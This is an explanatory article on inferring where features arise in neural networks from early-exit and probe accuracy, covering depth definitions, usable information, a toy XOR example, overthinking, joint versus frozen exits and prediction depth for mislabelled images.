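# Inferring the depth of features in neural networks from early-exit accuracy

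## What an early exit measures and what "depth of a feature" can mean

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer below, combines them using weights learned in training, and produces a new list, called the layer's activations. Scardapane, Scarpiniti and colleagues (2020), in *Why should we add early exits to neural networks?*, write a network of $L$ layers as a composition of functions, $f = f_L \circ \dots \circ f_1$, with $h_i = f_i(h_{i-1})$ for the activations after layer $i$ and $h_0$ for the input. Normally, only the last layer's output counts as the network's answer.

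An early exit is a readout $g_i$, usually much smaller than the network, that turns the activations $h_i$ into an answer without running the layers above $i$. The readout may be a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum. It may be a nearest-neighbour vote, which finds the stored examples with the closest activations and takes their most common label. In a language model, it may be the model's own output layer, applied directly to $h_i$.

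Engineers built early exits mainly to save time. *BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017) added one to LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits. About 94% of test images were classified at that exit, and the average running time on a CPU fell by a factor of 5.4 with almost no change in accuracy.

The same device can also be used for measurement. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to the activations at many points in a trained network and compared these "probes" to thermometers placed at different spots. Researchers plot the probes' accuracy against depth and use the curve to draw conclusions about features. A feature is a property of the input that the activations represent, such as a white patch in the corner of an image or the subject of a sentence. If accuracy jumps at layer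 12, the network may compute the feature there, but the curve alone does not show that it does.

### Exit accuracy as a kind of behaviour

The accuracy of exit $i$ is the probability that it gives the right answer $y$ on an input $x$:

$$a_i = P\left[\,g_i(h_i(x)) = y\,\right].$$

In practice, researchers estimate the accuracy $a_i$ of the exit at layer $i$ as the share of correct answers on a test set. To get a depth from these accuracies, they usually take the first layer $i$ at which $a_i \ge \tau \cdot a_L$, where $a_L$ is the accuracy at the last layer and $\tau$ is a fraction the researcher picks, say 0.95.

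The choice of $\tau$ deserves more care than it gets, because when accuracy climbs steadily through the network, the threshold largely determines the measured depth. Alain and Bengio's probes on ResNet-50, an image classifier built from 16 blocks of layers, reached 49% accuracy after block 13, 59% after block 14, 61% after block 15 and 69% after block 16. With 69% as $a_L$, the rule puts the depth of "what is in the picture" at block 16 for $\tau = 0.95$, block 14 for $\tau = 0.85$ and block 13 for $\tau = 0.7$.

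*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines behavioural interpretability as the study of a model through pairs of inputs and outputs, with the model treated as a black box. Mechanistic interpretability examines the internal computations that produce the output. Exit accuracy falls between the two. Measuring it requires access to the activations, which rules out closed models served over the internet, but the measurement records only answers. Each exit is a complete classifier, made of a truncated network with a readout on top, and $a_i$ is its test score. A curve of exit accuracies is therefore behavioural evidence about a family of shorter networks that share their lower layers.

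Early-exit accuracy, like any test score, doesn't show which computation produced the answers. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical input–output behaviour may run quite different computations, one of them relying on a brittle shortcut. The same is true of two exits, or of an exit and the full network it branches from. Barez and colleagues also define a feature more strictly than the definition above, requiring a structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour associated with it. Under their definition, an exit can identify only candidate features, because its accuracy doesn't establish that causal effect.

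### Available, settled, used

"The depth of a feature" can mean at least three things, and the rule with $\tau$ addresses only one of them.

Availability depth is the first layer at which a specified readout recovers the feature to a specified accuracy. It depends on the feature, the readout and the accuracy level, so a claim about it that omits the readout is incomplete. When the feature is the label itself, the rule above gives an availability depth.

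An input's settling depth is the first layer from which every readout agrees with the network's final answer. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) uses the version with nearest-neighbour readouts, which Baldock and colleagues introduced in 2021 as prediction depth. Settling does not require a correct answer, so an image that the network misclassifies can settle on its wrong label at the second layer. Answers can also keep changing where the accuracy curve is flat. Two neighbouring exits can each score 80% and still disagree on 40% of inputs if they never err on the same one.

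A feature's use depth is the set of layers, often a range, at which changing the feature's representation changes the network's output. Readings alone cannot establish it, because they don't change the representation.

A feature may become decodable long before the network uses it, for instance when later layers only copy it forward. The network can also use a feature while the feature is still in a form that the chosen readout cannot decode.

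### Why accuracy can rise when information cannot

Rising exit accuracy looks like information accumulating. In a plain feed-forward chain that is impossible. Information theory measures what one quantity reveals about another by their mutual information $I$, in bits, and the data-processing inequality holds that computing on data cannot increase it. Each layer works only on the activations of the layer before, so for the label $y$

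$$I(h_{i+1}; y) \le I(h_i; y).$$

The inequality still holds with ResNet-style skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, because the sum is still a function of that input. But the inequality applies only when the exit reads the whole layer. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each piece of the input has its own position with separate activations, and attention moves information between positions. An exit that reads a single position can therefore gain information about $y$ as depth increases.

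A whole layer, though, never contains more information about the label than the layer before it. Alain and Bengio discuss how probes can still do better at deeper layers. Their ResNet-50 probes had 99% error on the input and 31% after block 16, with error falling at 15 of the 16 steps. (Some of the 99% is due to the probe design. To keep the probes small, they pooled each channel of a layer into one number, which at the input leaves one number per colour.) They explain that a network distils representations that are convenient to compute with. For example, a file of raw bytes may contain the same information as the picture of a lion it encodes, but a person could only recognise the lion in time to react by seeing the picture.

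Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this idea exact. Fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that an observer may use, each of which turns an observation $x$ into a probability distribution over answers. The family must allow the observer to ignore $x$, which the symbol $\varnothing$ stands for. The remaining uncertainty about $Y$ is the lowest average penalty that any member of the family achieves, and $\mathcal{V}$-information is the drop in uncertainty that comes from seeing $X$:

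$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V} \mathbb E\left[-\log f[x](y)\right],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, $\mathcal{V}$-information equals ordinary mutual information. With a restricted family, the data-processing inequality no longer applies. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Plain text and cipher text determine each other, so an observer with unlimited computing power learns the same amount from either. An observer limited to ordinary language processing learns almost nothing from the cipher text, so decryption creates usable information.

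A readout is an observer of this limited kind, so an accuracy curve roughly tracks the information that the chosen family of readouts can extract, although accuracy counts right answers while $\mathcal{V}$-information scores probabilities. If the readout is allowed to be as large as the network, it can be a copy of the remaining layers. Every exit then matches the final accuracy, and every availability depth is zero.

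Accuracy can rise with depth even when the layers have learned nothing. Alain and Bengio also put probes on a small, untrained digit classifier with random weights, and test error fell from 8% to 2% along the network. Most of the fall came from the first nonlinear step.

### An example small enough to check

Suppose the input is two independent bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label $y$ is their exclusive or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise, so the input completely determines $y$.

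A linear exit on the input cannot exploit that. It multiplies each bit by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold, and no choice of weights gets all four combinations right. It can get at most three right, or 75%, for example by answering 1 whenever either bit is 1. A nonlinear exit can itself compute the exclusive or and score 100%.

Now let the network's first layer compute two numbers, the sum $s = x_1 + x_2$ and the product $p = x_1 \text{ AND } x_2$, which is 1 only if both bits are. Then

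$$y = s - 2p,$$

and a linear exit after this layer scores 100%. The layer has added no information. It has in fact destroyed some, because $s$ and $p$ no longer reveal which of the two bits was the 1. The pair of input bits carried 2 bits of information and the pair $(s, p)$ carries 1.5. About the label, both carry exactly 1 bit.

Measured as $\mathcal{V}$-information the change is as large as it could be. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be logistic regression, the standard linear classifier that outputs probabilities. On the raw bits its best policy is to give every case a probability of one half, so the input holds 0 bits of usable information about $y$. After the first layer it holds 1 bit. (This also means that an exit that someone trains in the usual way on the raw bits may not even reach the 75% that is open to it.)

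We next add a third input bit $c$, which equals $y$ in 95% of cases whatever the values of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The first layer computes $s$ and $p$ as before and drops $c$, so the network does not use it, but an exit at the input still can.

| Exit | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy where $c$ and $y$ conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Input, linear, reads $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 75% | 75% |
| Input, reads $c$ alone | 95% | 0% |
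| Input, linear, reads all three bits | 96.25% | 25% |
| Input, nonlinear, reads $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 100% | 100% |
| After first layer, linear | 100% | 100% |

The 96.25% comes from a rule such as "answer 1 if $2c - x_1 - x_2$ exceeds one half", which outputs the value of $c$ except when all three bits are 1.

With $\tau = 0.95$ and linear exits on everything available, the depth rule puts the label at layer 1 when $c$ is not in the input and at layer 0 when it is. The network does the same computation and gives the same answers in both cases. With $c$ in the input, a threshold of 0.97 would return the depth to layer 1, but only because of the particular numbers in this example.

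### What the inference takes for granted

If the exits score well from layer $i$ onward, we still need six assumptions to conclude that the network has computed the feature by layer $i$ and uses it. The toy network violates most of these assumptions.

1. The readout neither misses the feature nor computes it. The linear exit on the raw bits misses an exclusive or that is fully present, and the nonlinear exit computes one that the network has not yet computed. There is no neutral strength in between. Barez and colleagues advise simple readouts, a comparison with the same readout on random representations, and scores that penalise complexity; control tasks, which test whether a probe can learn arbitrary labels, serve a related purpose. They also warn against concluding from a probe's low accuracy that the network does not encode a property. Data matters too: Xu and colleagues prove a bound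 on the error in estimating $\mathcal{V}$-information which loosens as the family of predictors grows richer and tightens with more examples, so a powerful readout with few examples deserves little trust.

2. Attaching exits leaves the network unchanged. This holds if researchers first train the network, then freeze its weights and train only the readouts. Laskaridis, Kouris and Lane (2021), in *Adaptive Inference through Early-Exit Networks*, note that this procedure leaves the final exit intact, whereas joint training lets the exits interfere with one another. Teerapittayanon and colleagues trained jointly, on a weighted sum of the errors at all exits, and found that giving early exits more weight improved the later ones. That is welcome in a product. For measuring depth it is a problem, since the early layers have now trained to be readable, and the curve describes a different network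 from the one without exits.

3. Accuracy on the label tracks one feature. At the input, $c$ carries the score and the exclusive or contributes almost nothing. Only the cases where they conflict expose this, and they make up 5% of the data. Murali and colleagues produced the same situation in images by stacking a handwritten digit above an item of clothing, with both halves predicting the label. Their classifier scored 99.95% on such pairs and 50.75%, about chance, once they blanked out the digit. The confusion also runs the other way. Train an exit after the toy network's first layer to predict $c$, which that layer has thrown away, and it will score 95%, simply by computing $y$.

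4. The network uses whatever a readout can extract. An exit at the input recovers $c$ perfectly, and no change to $c$ ever alters the network's answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines this gap in a language model, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate components. The study compared the components on which a probe puts most weight with those to which the model's true-or-false answer is most sensitive, then intervened on both groups. Many of the probe's components turned out to be diagnostic signs with little influence on behaviour.

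5. Layers share a format that the readout understands. A readout that researchers fit afresh at each layer adapts to whatever format it finds there, within its limits. One borrowed from the end of the network does not, and this is the position of the logit lens, which applies a language model's output layer to intermediate activations. Suppose the toy network had a layer that stored $p$ and $s$ in reverse order. A fresh linear exit would score 100% there. The formula $s - 2p$, applied to the swapped numbers, would answer 0 every time and score 50%. A low score from a borrowed readout can thus mean an absent feature or just an unfamiliar arrangement.

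6. The feature arises at one depth and persists. The rule reports the first layer to cross the threshold and is silent about what happens afterwards. In the toy network an exit can read $x_1$ perfectly at the input and with only 75% accuracy one layer later. A large network may also compute a feature twice, in different places, or build it up across many layers with no moment of arrival to find.

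Researchers can address several of these problems by freezing the network, reporting results for more than one readout, testing on conflicting cases, and showing the whole curve. The fourth problem would remain, because researchers can't use an exit, however carefully built, to distinguish a feature that drives the answer from one that is present in the activations but unused.

### Changing the network to see what it uses

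To find out what a network uses, researchers change something inside it and watch the output. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, for example by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and check whether performance drops. In activation patching, they replace an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from a run on another input. If the output moves towards the answer for that other input, the patched activation has a causal influence on the answer. According to Barez and colleagues, ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, while patching can test whether what the component carries is sufficient to produce it.

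On the toy network, overwriting $c$ at the input has no effect. Setting $p$ to zero after the first layer cuts accuracy from 100% to 75%, because the network now gets the case where both bits are 1 wrong. Patching $p$ from the input $(1, 0)$ into a run on $(1, 1)$ flips the answer from 0 to 1. A risk of patching is that it can create states no real input produces, as it does here by leaving the layer at $s = 2$ and $p = 0$. An ablation that has no effect does not prove that the feature is unused, since another part of the network may carry the same information.

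In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared linear probes with activation patching on a 12-layer vision transformer they had trained to count black shapes in an image. The model has a position for each piece of the image, plus a CLS token from which it reads off the final answer. They ran the model on an image with two shapes and on a copy with one shape removed, then copied the activation of the shape that appears in both images from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. In the middle layers, this changed the model's count from 1 to 2, although probes could recover the count only weakly from such positions. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from these positions with over 90% accuracy, but patching them had no effect. Probes on the CLS token passed 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only near the final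 layer.

So the count became available after it was used in one part of this network and before it was used in another. The evidence is limited to one trained model, toy images and 20 image pairs. With three or four shapes, the patches often restored only part of the missing count. This suggests the middle-layer positions carried something coarser than an exact number, which would also help explain why a probe for the exact number did poorly.

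*Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) examines how a language model represents the expertise of the other party in a conversation when no one states it outright. Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, played both sides of 28 conversations about planning research, in the roles of a high-school student, a junior researcher, a researcher and a professor. Linear probes on the activations just before the model's next turn identified the partner's level best at layer 8, with 79% accuracy against 25% for guessing, and their accuracy fell to near chance by layer 40. Okamoto and Sarti then added the difference between two conversations' activations at a given layer and measured how much of it reached a fixed probe at the last layer, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). The effect was 0.01 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36.

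The layer-8 result is a clear reason not to infer the depth at which the model uses a feature from a peak in probe accuracy. The late-layer result is weaker than it looks, because some of the rise towards 1 follows from the design. Adding the full difference turns one conversation's activation into the other's, and a later patch leaves fewer layers to undo this before the final probe. The paper's own curve also shows that partner expertise is barely decodable at the depth of that final probe. A check on the model's output helps somewhat, since late patches replaced about a third of its five most likely next words and patches at layer 8 replaced almost none. But the late difference carries everything that distinguishes the two conversations by then, so a change in wording need not come from the partner's expertise.

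## Internal classifiers on image networks

The layer-by-layer accuracy curve goes back to Alain and Bengio, who probed two large classifiers of photographs, ResNet-50 and Inception v3, and a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, and each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel. In the digit network, they placed a probe before and after every convolution, activation function and pooling step. After training, the probes' test error fell steadily from each point to the next, apart from one small kink. The decline in Inception v3 was almost as regular.

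The regularity surprised Alain and Bengio, because training pushes only the last layer to make the classes linearly separable. The probes could not have caused it, since the researchers had blocked the probes' training signal from reaching the network.

They had less control over how much of a layer each probe received. One point in Inception v3 has 426,320 activations, too many for a probe of manageable size, so each probe read 1,000 activations picked at random, which is a quarter of the smallest layers and about 0.2% of the largest. The probes on ResNet-50 also differed in their number of inputs, because each read one number per channel. At three places in that network the image grid shrinks and the number of channels doubles, and one might expect the representation to change abruptly there. Probe error went from 88% to 87% at the first place, from 76% to 77% at the second and from 51%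 to 41% at the third. Only the third looks like a jump, and the doubling of the probe's inputs may have contributed to it.

Alain and Bengio also used probes to find idle layers. They built a digit classifier with 128 layers, far too many for the task, and added a connection that let the signal skip the first half. The network then trained successfully, but the probes found no useful signal in the half that it could skip. In this case low probe accuracy suggests that the network makes little use of those layers, since layers with no readable information about the digit probably contribute little to the answer. Removing them and checking whether accuracy held would test this directly.

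### Six exits on four networks

An accuracy curve averages over images, so it doesn't show what happens to any one of them. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019) used early exits, which they call internal classifiers, to follow individual images through a network. They tested four convolutional networks (VGG-16, ResNet-56, Wide ResNet and MobileNet) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain tiny colour pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and on Tiny ImageNet, which has slightly larger pictures in 200 classes. These networks and datasets are small by current standards, and the paper matters today mainly for its method.

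Each network had six exits, at the layers closest to 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the arithmetic operations in a full run, so depth here means the share of computation completed rather than the number of layers. Each exit shrinks every channel to a grid of at most 4 × 4 numbers, using a learned mixture of averages and maxima, then applies a single linear layer. Without the shrinking, the exits would have made some networks up to 18 times larger. Kaya and colleagues kept the exits simple partly to avoid interfering with what they were trying to observe.

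The main example is a VGG-16 that classifies 59% of Tiny ImageNet test images correctly. With the network frozen and only the exits trained, the first exit got 24% of the images right. The next five added 15%, 14%, 6%, 8% and 4% that no earlier exit had got right, and the final layer added another 4%. Every exit and the final layer misclassified the remaining 25%. About 95% of CIFAR-10 images were classified correctly by at least one exit before the final layer, compared with 81% for CIFAR-100 and 69% for Tiny ImageNet.

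This method assigns each image to the first exit that classifies it correctly, even if the next exit misclassifies it, so the first correct exit can come well before the settling depth.

### Correct answers that later layers lose

The same VGG-16 misclassified 41% of the test images. An earlier exit had classified roughly two fifths of these correctly, or 16% of all test images. Across the networks and datasets, this share of the errors reached about half. Kaya and colleagues call such errors the destructive effect of "overthinking".

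Luck may explain some of these correct answers, because six exits provide six chances to be right. On CIFAR-10, six independent blind guesses among ten classes would include the right one 47% of the time. The figure of about half also appears to come from CIFAR-10, where the four networks had error rates between 6% and 9% and earlier exits had the right answer for 4% of images. The Tiny ImageNet result is more persuasive, since six blind guesses among 200 classes would include the right one only 3% of the time. Exits don't guess blindly, but one that has narrowed a picture down to a few breeds of cat can still pick the right breed by accident.

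Kaya and colleagues suggest that later layers pick up misleading detail. They found 46 images that only the first exit classified correctly, and they made heat maps of the regions that influenced each classification. In the examples they show, the first exit relied on an object's general shape and the final layer on fine detail. In one picture of a banana, the exposed top seems to have led the final layer to classify the image as "ice cream". The examples give some support to this explanation, which Kaya and colleagues offer as a hypothesis and did not test by changing the network.

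Voorhout (2022), in *Explaining overthinking in Multi-Scale Dense networks*, a master's thesis, doubts that the explanation holds generally. Multi-Scale Dense Networks, or MSDNets, keep a coarse view of the whole image at every layer, so their early and late exits should not differ much in how much of the picture they take in. Even so, for about 18% of CIFAR-100 test images, one exit gave the right answer and a later one gave a wrong answer. (Voorhout counts any later exit, while Kaya and colleagues count only the final layer, so the two rates aren't comparable.)

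To test whether exits specialise in certain kinds of image, Voorhout trained a separate network to predict from the image alone which exit suited it best. On artificial digit puzzles with built-in levels of difficulty, the predictor was right 52% of the time, against 27% for always naming the most common exit. On CIFAR-100, where it chose only between the first and last exits, it was right 43% of the time. Voorhout concludes that randomness in training more likely caused the lost answers, but the evidence for this is weak. The CIFAR-100 predictor had at most 10,000 training images, and its score was below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that what it learned did not carry over to the test images. Retraining the same MSDNet from several random starts and checking whether it loses the same images each time would better distinguish specialisation from randomness.

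Kaya and colleagues also examined a network with a backdoor, meaning that someone had tampered with its training so that a hidden mark in an image triggers a wrong answer. The full network classified 12% of marked images correctly, compared with 87% at its fourth exit, 76% at its fifth and 38% at its sixth. When Kaya and colleagues let the network stop at the first sufficiently confident exit, accuracy on marked images rose to 84%. These results locate the stretch of the network where the mark starts to change the exits' answers, but not the layer that detects the mark, because the exits were trained to name the object. An exit trained to report the mark might succeed much earlier.

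### Frozen exits and joint exits

The results so far from Kaya and colleagues come from frozen networks. They also trained each network from scratch together with its exits, minimising

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{final}}+\sum_{i=1}^{6}\tau_i\,\mathcal L_i ,$$

where $\mathcal L_i$ is the error penalty at exit $i$ and $\tau_i$ is its weight. Each weight starts at 0.01 and rises during training to the exit's share of the full computation, from 0.15 for the first exit to 0.9 for the sixth.

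The following table gives their results on Tiny ImageNet. The column headings show percentages of the original network's final accuracy, and exits are numbered from 1 to 6.

| Network and original accuracy | Exit closest to 80%, frozen | Exit closest to 80%, joint | Exit closest to 90%, frozen | Exit closest to 90%, joint | Best exit's accuracy, frozen | Best exit's accuracy, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
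| VGG-16, 58.6% | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 59.3% | 63.1% |
| ResNet-56, 53.9% | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| Wide ResNet, 60.3% | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| MobileNet, 59.3% | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 58.3% | 59.6% |

In VGG-16, the exit closest to 80% of the original accuracy moves from 45% of the computation to 30%. In Wide ResNet, it moves from 75% to 45%. The six exits are spaced so coarsely that in ResNet-56 the same exit is closest to both 80% and 90%, but the shift is toward earlier exits in all four networks.

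Exits trained on a frozen Wide ResNet show an object's class becoming available about three quarters of the way through the network, while exits trained jointly with the network show it before the halfway point. Only the frozen result describes the original network, because joint training changes the network's weights.

Joint training makes the early layers more readable because the loss at each exit changes the weights of every layer below it. By the end of training, the loss weights for the six exits add up to 3.15, compared with 1 for the final output, although each loss's effect on the layers also depends on the size of its gradient. A jointly trained exit that scores well at 30% of the computation therefore shows only that this architecture can make the class readable by that point.

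### How joint training alters the layers

The most direct evidence on this comes from *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* (Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024), which compares frozen exits and joint training with a mixed procedure. The mixed procedure trains the network alone first, then together with its exits.

One of their tests checks whether two trained networks are variants of the same solution. After matching corresponding neurons, they moved the weights in a straight line from one network to the other and measured the error along the way. The error stayed low between a ResNet-20 with frozen exits and one from the mixed procedure. The jointly trained network was in a different region, separated from them by high error.

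They also measured the numerical rank of each layer, which is the number of independent directions that its activations span over a set of inputs. Rank normally falls towards the end of a network. When the exits could influence the layers, rank rose throughout the network, and the estimated mutual information between the input and each layer rose in the early layers and fell in the last ones. Mutual information estimates are rough for activations with many dimensions, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

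Results from the mixed procedure show particularly clearly why inferring depth requires caution. Kubaty and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and let images leave at the first confident exit, under a limit on average computation. With the full budget, the network with frozen exits scored 78.4% and the one from the mixed procedure scored 78.3%. With a quarter of the budget, they scored 10.2% and 49.5%. The network from the mixed procedure has much more readable information about the class in its early layers, a difference that final accuracy doesn't reveal.

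Researchers disagree about whether training exits jointly with the network harms its final accuracy. In *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification* (2017), which introduced MSDNets, Huang, Chen and colleagues added a single exit to a ResNet at one of six positions and trained the two together on CIFAR-100. The final accuracy fell by up to 7%, with larger drops for earlier exits. They suggest that the early layers discard information that the later layers need but the exit does not, though they did not measure this loss. Kaya and colleagues, by contrast, found that joint training often improved the original accuracy. Weighting may explain some of the difference, since Kaya and colleagues gave early exits little weight while Huang and colleagues weighted the exit and the final answer equally. In Kubaty and colleagues' experiments, joint training lowered full-budget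 accuracy on ImageNet but raised it for several networks on CIFAR-100.

The position of the exits also matters. Kubaty and colleagues tried seven placements on a ResNet-50 with Tiny ImageNet. Full-budget accuracy stayed between 65.7% and 65.8% with frozen exits but ranged from 64.9% to 67.2% with joint training, so moving the jointly trained exits changed the network they were supposed to measure. The experiment recorded only accuracy, and how placement changes the representations remains an open question.

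Both kinds of training are still in use. According to *Balancing Stability and Plasticity in Sequentially Trained Early-Exiting Neural Networks* (2026), joint training has become the predominant approach. Joint training can produce many different networks, because designers choose how much weight the exits get during training. *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits* (2026) expresses this choice as a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, with larger values giving the exits more weight. For large pretrained transformers, *Theoretical Guarantees for One-Shot Magnitude Pruning and Compute-Adaptive Early Exit* (2026) describes freezing the network as a common alternative to retraining it. The exit analysed in that paper learns to reproduce the network's final score instead of the true label, so the depth inferred from it is closer to a settling depth than to an availability depth.

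Even when the network is frozen, early-exit accuracy depends on the exit classifier. In a frozen vision transformer that Kubaty and colleagues trained on Tiny ImageNet, replacing one-layer exits with larger two-layer exits raised accuracy at a quarter of the budget from 26.4% to 34.0%. After mixed training, the same change made almost no difference. *A Comparative Study of CNN Optimization Methods for Edge AI* (2026), which used frozen image networks with one exit at a time, reports that the early layers of lightweight networks needed more elaborate exits than a simple classifier. Differences in measured depth between two networks can therefore come from their exits.

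### Why later layers need not reuse an early answer

In a frozen network, the exit is a side branch whose output never re-enters the network. The next layer receives the activations $h_i$, not the exit's prediction $g_i(h_i)$, and may combine them in a completely different way than the exit does. The network therefore need not reach an answer and then abandon it, as the word "overthinking" suggests.

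A layer might have two activations, $u$ and $v$, that are each usually positive for cats and negative for dogs. If the exit uses only $u$ and the later layers use only $v$, the exit and the full network will both score well and mostly agree. But for a cat with positive $u$ and negative $v$, the exit will output "cat" and the network will output "dog". Kaya and colleagues' count would record this as a correct answer that the network lost, although the later layers never used $u$.

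In a DenseNet, each layer connects directly to all later layers. Huang and colleagues found that adding a jointly trained early exit reduced final accuracy much less in a DenseNet than in a ResNet. They explain that the DenseNet's later layers can bypass the features that serve the early exit and use features from the layers before them. If they are right, a DenseNet can have a good early exit and a good final answer that depend on partly different features.

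Voorhout added an explicit link from each exit of an MSDNet to the next and trained the earlier exits to imitate the last. The share of CIFAR-100 images that one exit classified correctly but a later exit got wrong fell from 18.5% to 14.3%. Because Voorhout made both changes together, the result doesn't show how much the links contributed. It also concerns information passed between exits, not how the layers of an ordinary network process their activations.

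An intervention could answer the question for a frozen network. A researcher would remove from $h_i$ the directions that the exit uses, run the remaining layers on the result, and compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. The later layers would not need the information behind the early answer if the final answer stayed the same. If the final answer were lost, they would depend on those directions, though possibly for something other than the class that the exit predicts from them. Kaya and colleagues compared the exits' answers but did not alter the activations, so their results cannot distinguish between these cases.

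## Whether later layers memorise mislabelled images

If someone changes the label of one cat photograph in a training set to "truck", a large enough network will eventually classify that photograph as a truck while still classifying other cats correctly. No general rule about cats or trucks predicts the changed label, so the network must have learned something specific to that image. Researchers call this memorisation, and they often induce it by changing some labels at random.

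Layer-by-layer readings suggest that networks memorise mislabelled images in their last layers. Unlike in the work on overthinking, researchers have also tested this by altering the layers, and the results only partly support it.

### Computing prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured when a network's answer to each image settles. Their procedure has three steps:

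1. Train the network, freeze it, and record the activations of every training image at the input, after a series of layers, and at the final output.
2. For the image in question, take a nearest-neighbour vote at each of these points, using the 30 closest training images.
3. Find the settling depth, the first point from which every vote matches the network's final answer.

With $v_l(x)$ for the vote at point $l$ and $\hat y(x)$ for the network's answer, the prediction depth is

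$$\mathrm{PD}(x)=\min\{\,l : v_j(x)=\hat y(x)\ \text{for all } j\ge l\,\}.$$

An image with the votes deer, cat, deer, cat, cat and the final answer "cat" has a prediction depth of 3, counting the input as point 0. The first vote for "cat" doesn't count because the next vote is "deer". Using 3 or 10 neighbours instead of 30 made little difference to the accuracy of the votes.

Baldock and colleagues applied this to two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, and to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. They used four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion MNIST (items of clothing) and SVHN (house numbers). For each of the twelve combinations they trained 250 models, each time holding out a random tenth of the training images, so each image was held out of about 25 models and used to train the rest.

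Images whose predictions settled in early layers were more likely to be classified correctly. More of the models also agreed on their answers, whether or not those answers were right. The lower bound on the share of models that agreed with the majority answer fell linearly as prediction depth increased. An image's prediction depth in a single model predicted how well 24 other models would agree on it. Images that settled in early layers also tended to be those the network learned early in training.

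An image's depth can differ depending on whether the network trained on it. For some images, the network's prediction settled early when the image was held out, nearly always on a class other than its label, but settled late when the image was in the training set. Baldock and colleagues found this pattern in mislabelled images and in correctly labelled images that look like something else, such as birds in flight against a blue sky, which resemble aeroplanes.

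Another group of images settled late when held out of training and early when included in it. For the 100 most extreme of these in CIFAR-10, the vote at layer 4 was right 98% of the time and the full network 25% of the time. Much of this apparently strong overthinking comes from how the images were selected. Early settling in training means that the early votes already match the label, and late settling when held out means that the network's final answer differs from the earlier votes. Finding these images also requires their true labels, which a user of the network would not have.

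### Training on 40% random labels

To study memorisation, Baldock and colleagues randomised 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels and trained VGG16 until it had learned them. They plotted the accuracy of the votes at each layer. For the mislabelled images, the votes at first increasingly gave the original class, then switched to the random label in later layers. During training, the network had likewise first classified a mislabelled cat as a cat and only later learned its assigned label.

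Baldock and colleagues connect this result to the claim that "early layers generalize while later layers memorize", which they attribute to *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues, 2021). Stephenson and colleagues shuffled some of the labels and measured how easily flat boundaries could separate the classes at each layer. In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, the early layers still grouped images by their true classes at the end of training. Grouping by the shuffled labels appeared abruptly in the last convolutional layers.

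A more recent readout also recovers the true classes from networks that have memorised wrong labels. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) classified images by projecting their activations onto a subspace for each class. When 80% of the CIFAR-100 labels were corrupted, this readout exceeded the test accuracy of the underlying AlexNet by 45%. In a small digit classifier with low to moderate corruption, the training images' true labels could still be recovered well from a middle layer.

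In all these readings, the wrong label takes over late. Baldock and colleagues conclude from prediction depth only that predictions made in early layers are more likely to be consistent, which is narrower than the claim that later layers memorise. Their conclusion is about the network's answers, and does not establish which weights make it give the wrong one.

### What a nearest-neighbour vote can detect

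The vote has a built-in delay for mislabelled images. Suppose a layer places a photograph of a cat, mislabelled "truck", among other cats. Even with 40% of labels randomised, most of those cats are still labelled "cat", so the vote gives "cat". It can give "truck" only after the network has moved the photograph among images labelled "truck". An earlier layer might already contain a signal that identifies this photograph, but the vote would miss it.

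A linear readout gives a much shallower depth than the nearest-neighbour votes. Baldock and colleagues fitted logistic regression to the activations of VGG16 and found that it completely separated the CIFAR-10 training classes after the first convolution, so by this measure the answer for every training image would be available almost immediately. The nearest-neighbour votes reached comparable accuracy only much later in the network, once the classes had formed tight clusters.

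The readout itself probably accounts for much of that early success. VGG16's first layer describes an image with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid, or 65,536 numbers, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. A linear classifier with that many inputs can fit random labels. Testing it on images left out of the fit would normally solve this problem, but it doesn't when the labels are random. A readout trained on a mislabelled image may itself memorise the label, while one trained without that image can give the wrong label only where the network has already made the image resemble its assigned class. Whichever images it is trained on, an ordinary readout therefore can't detect a stored label that has not yet affected how the network represents the image.

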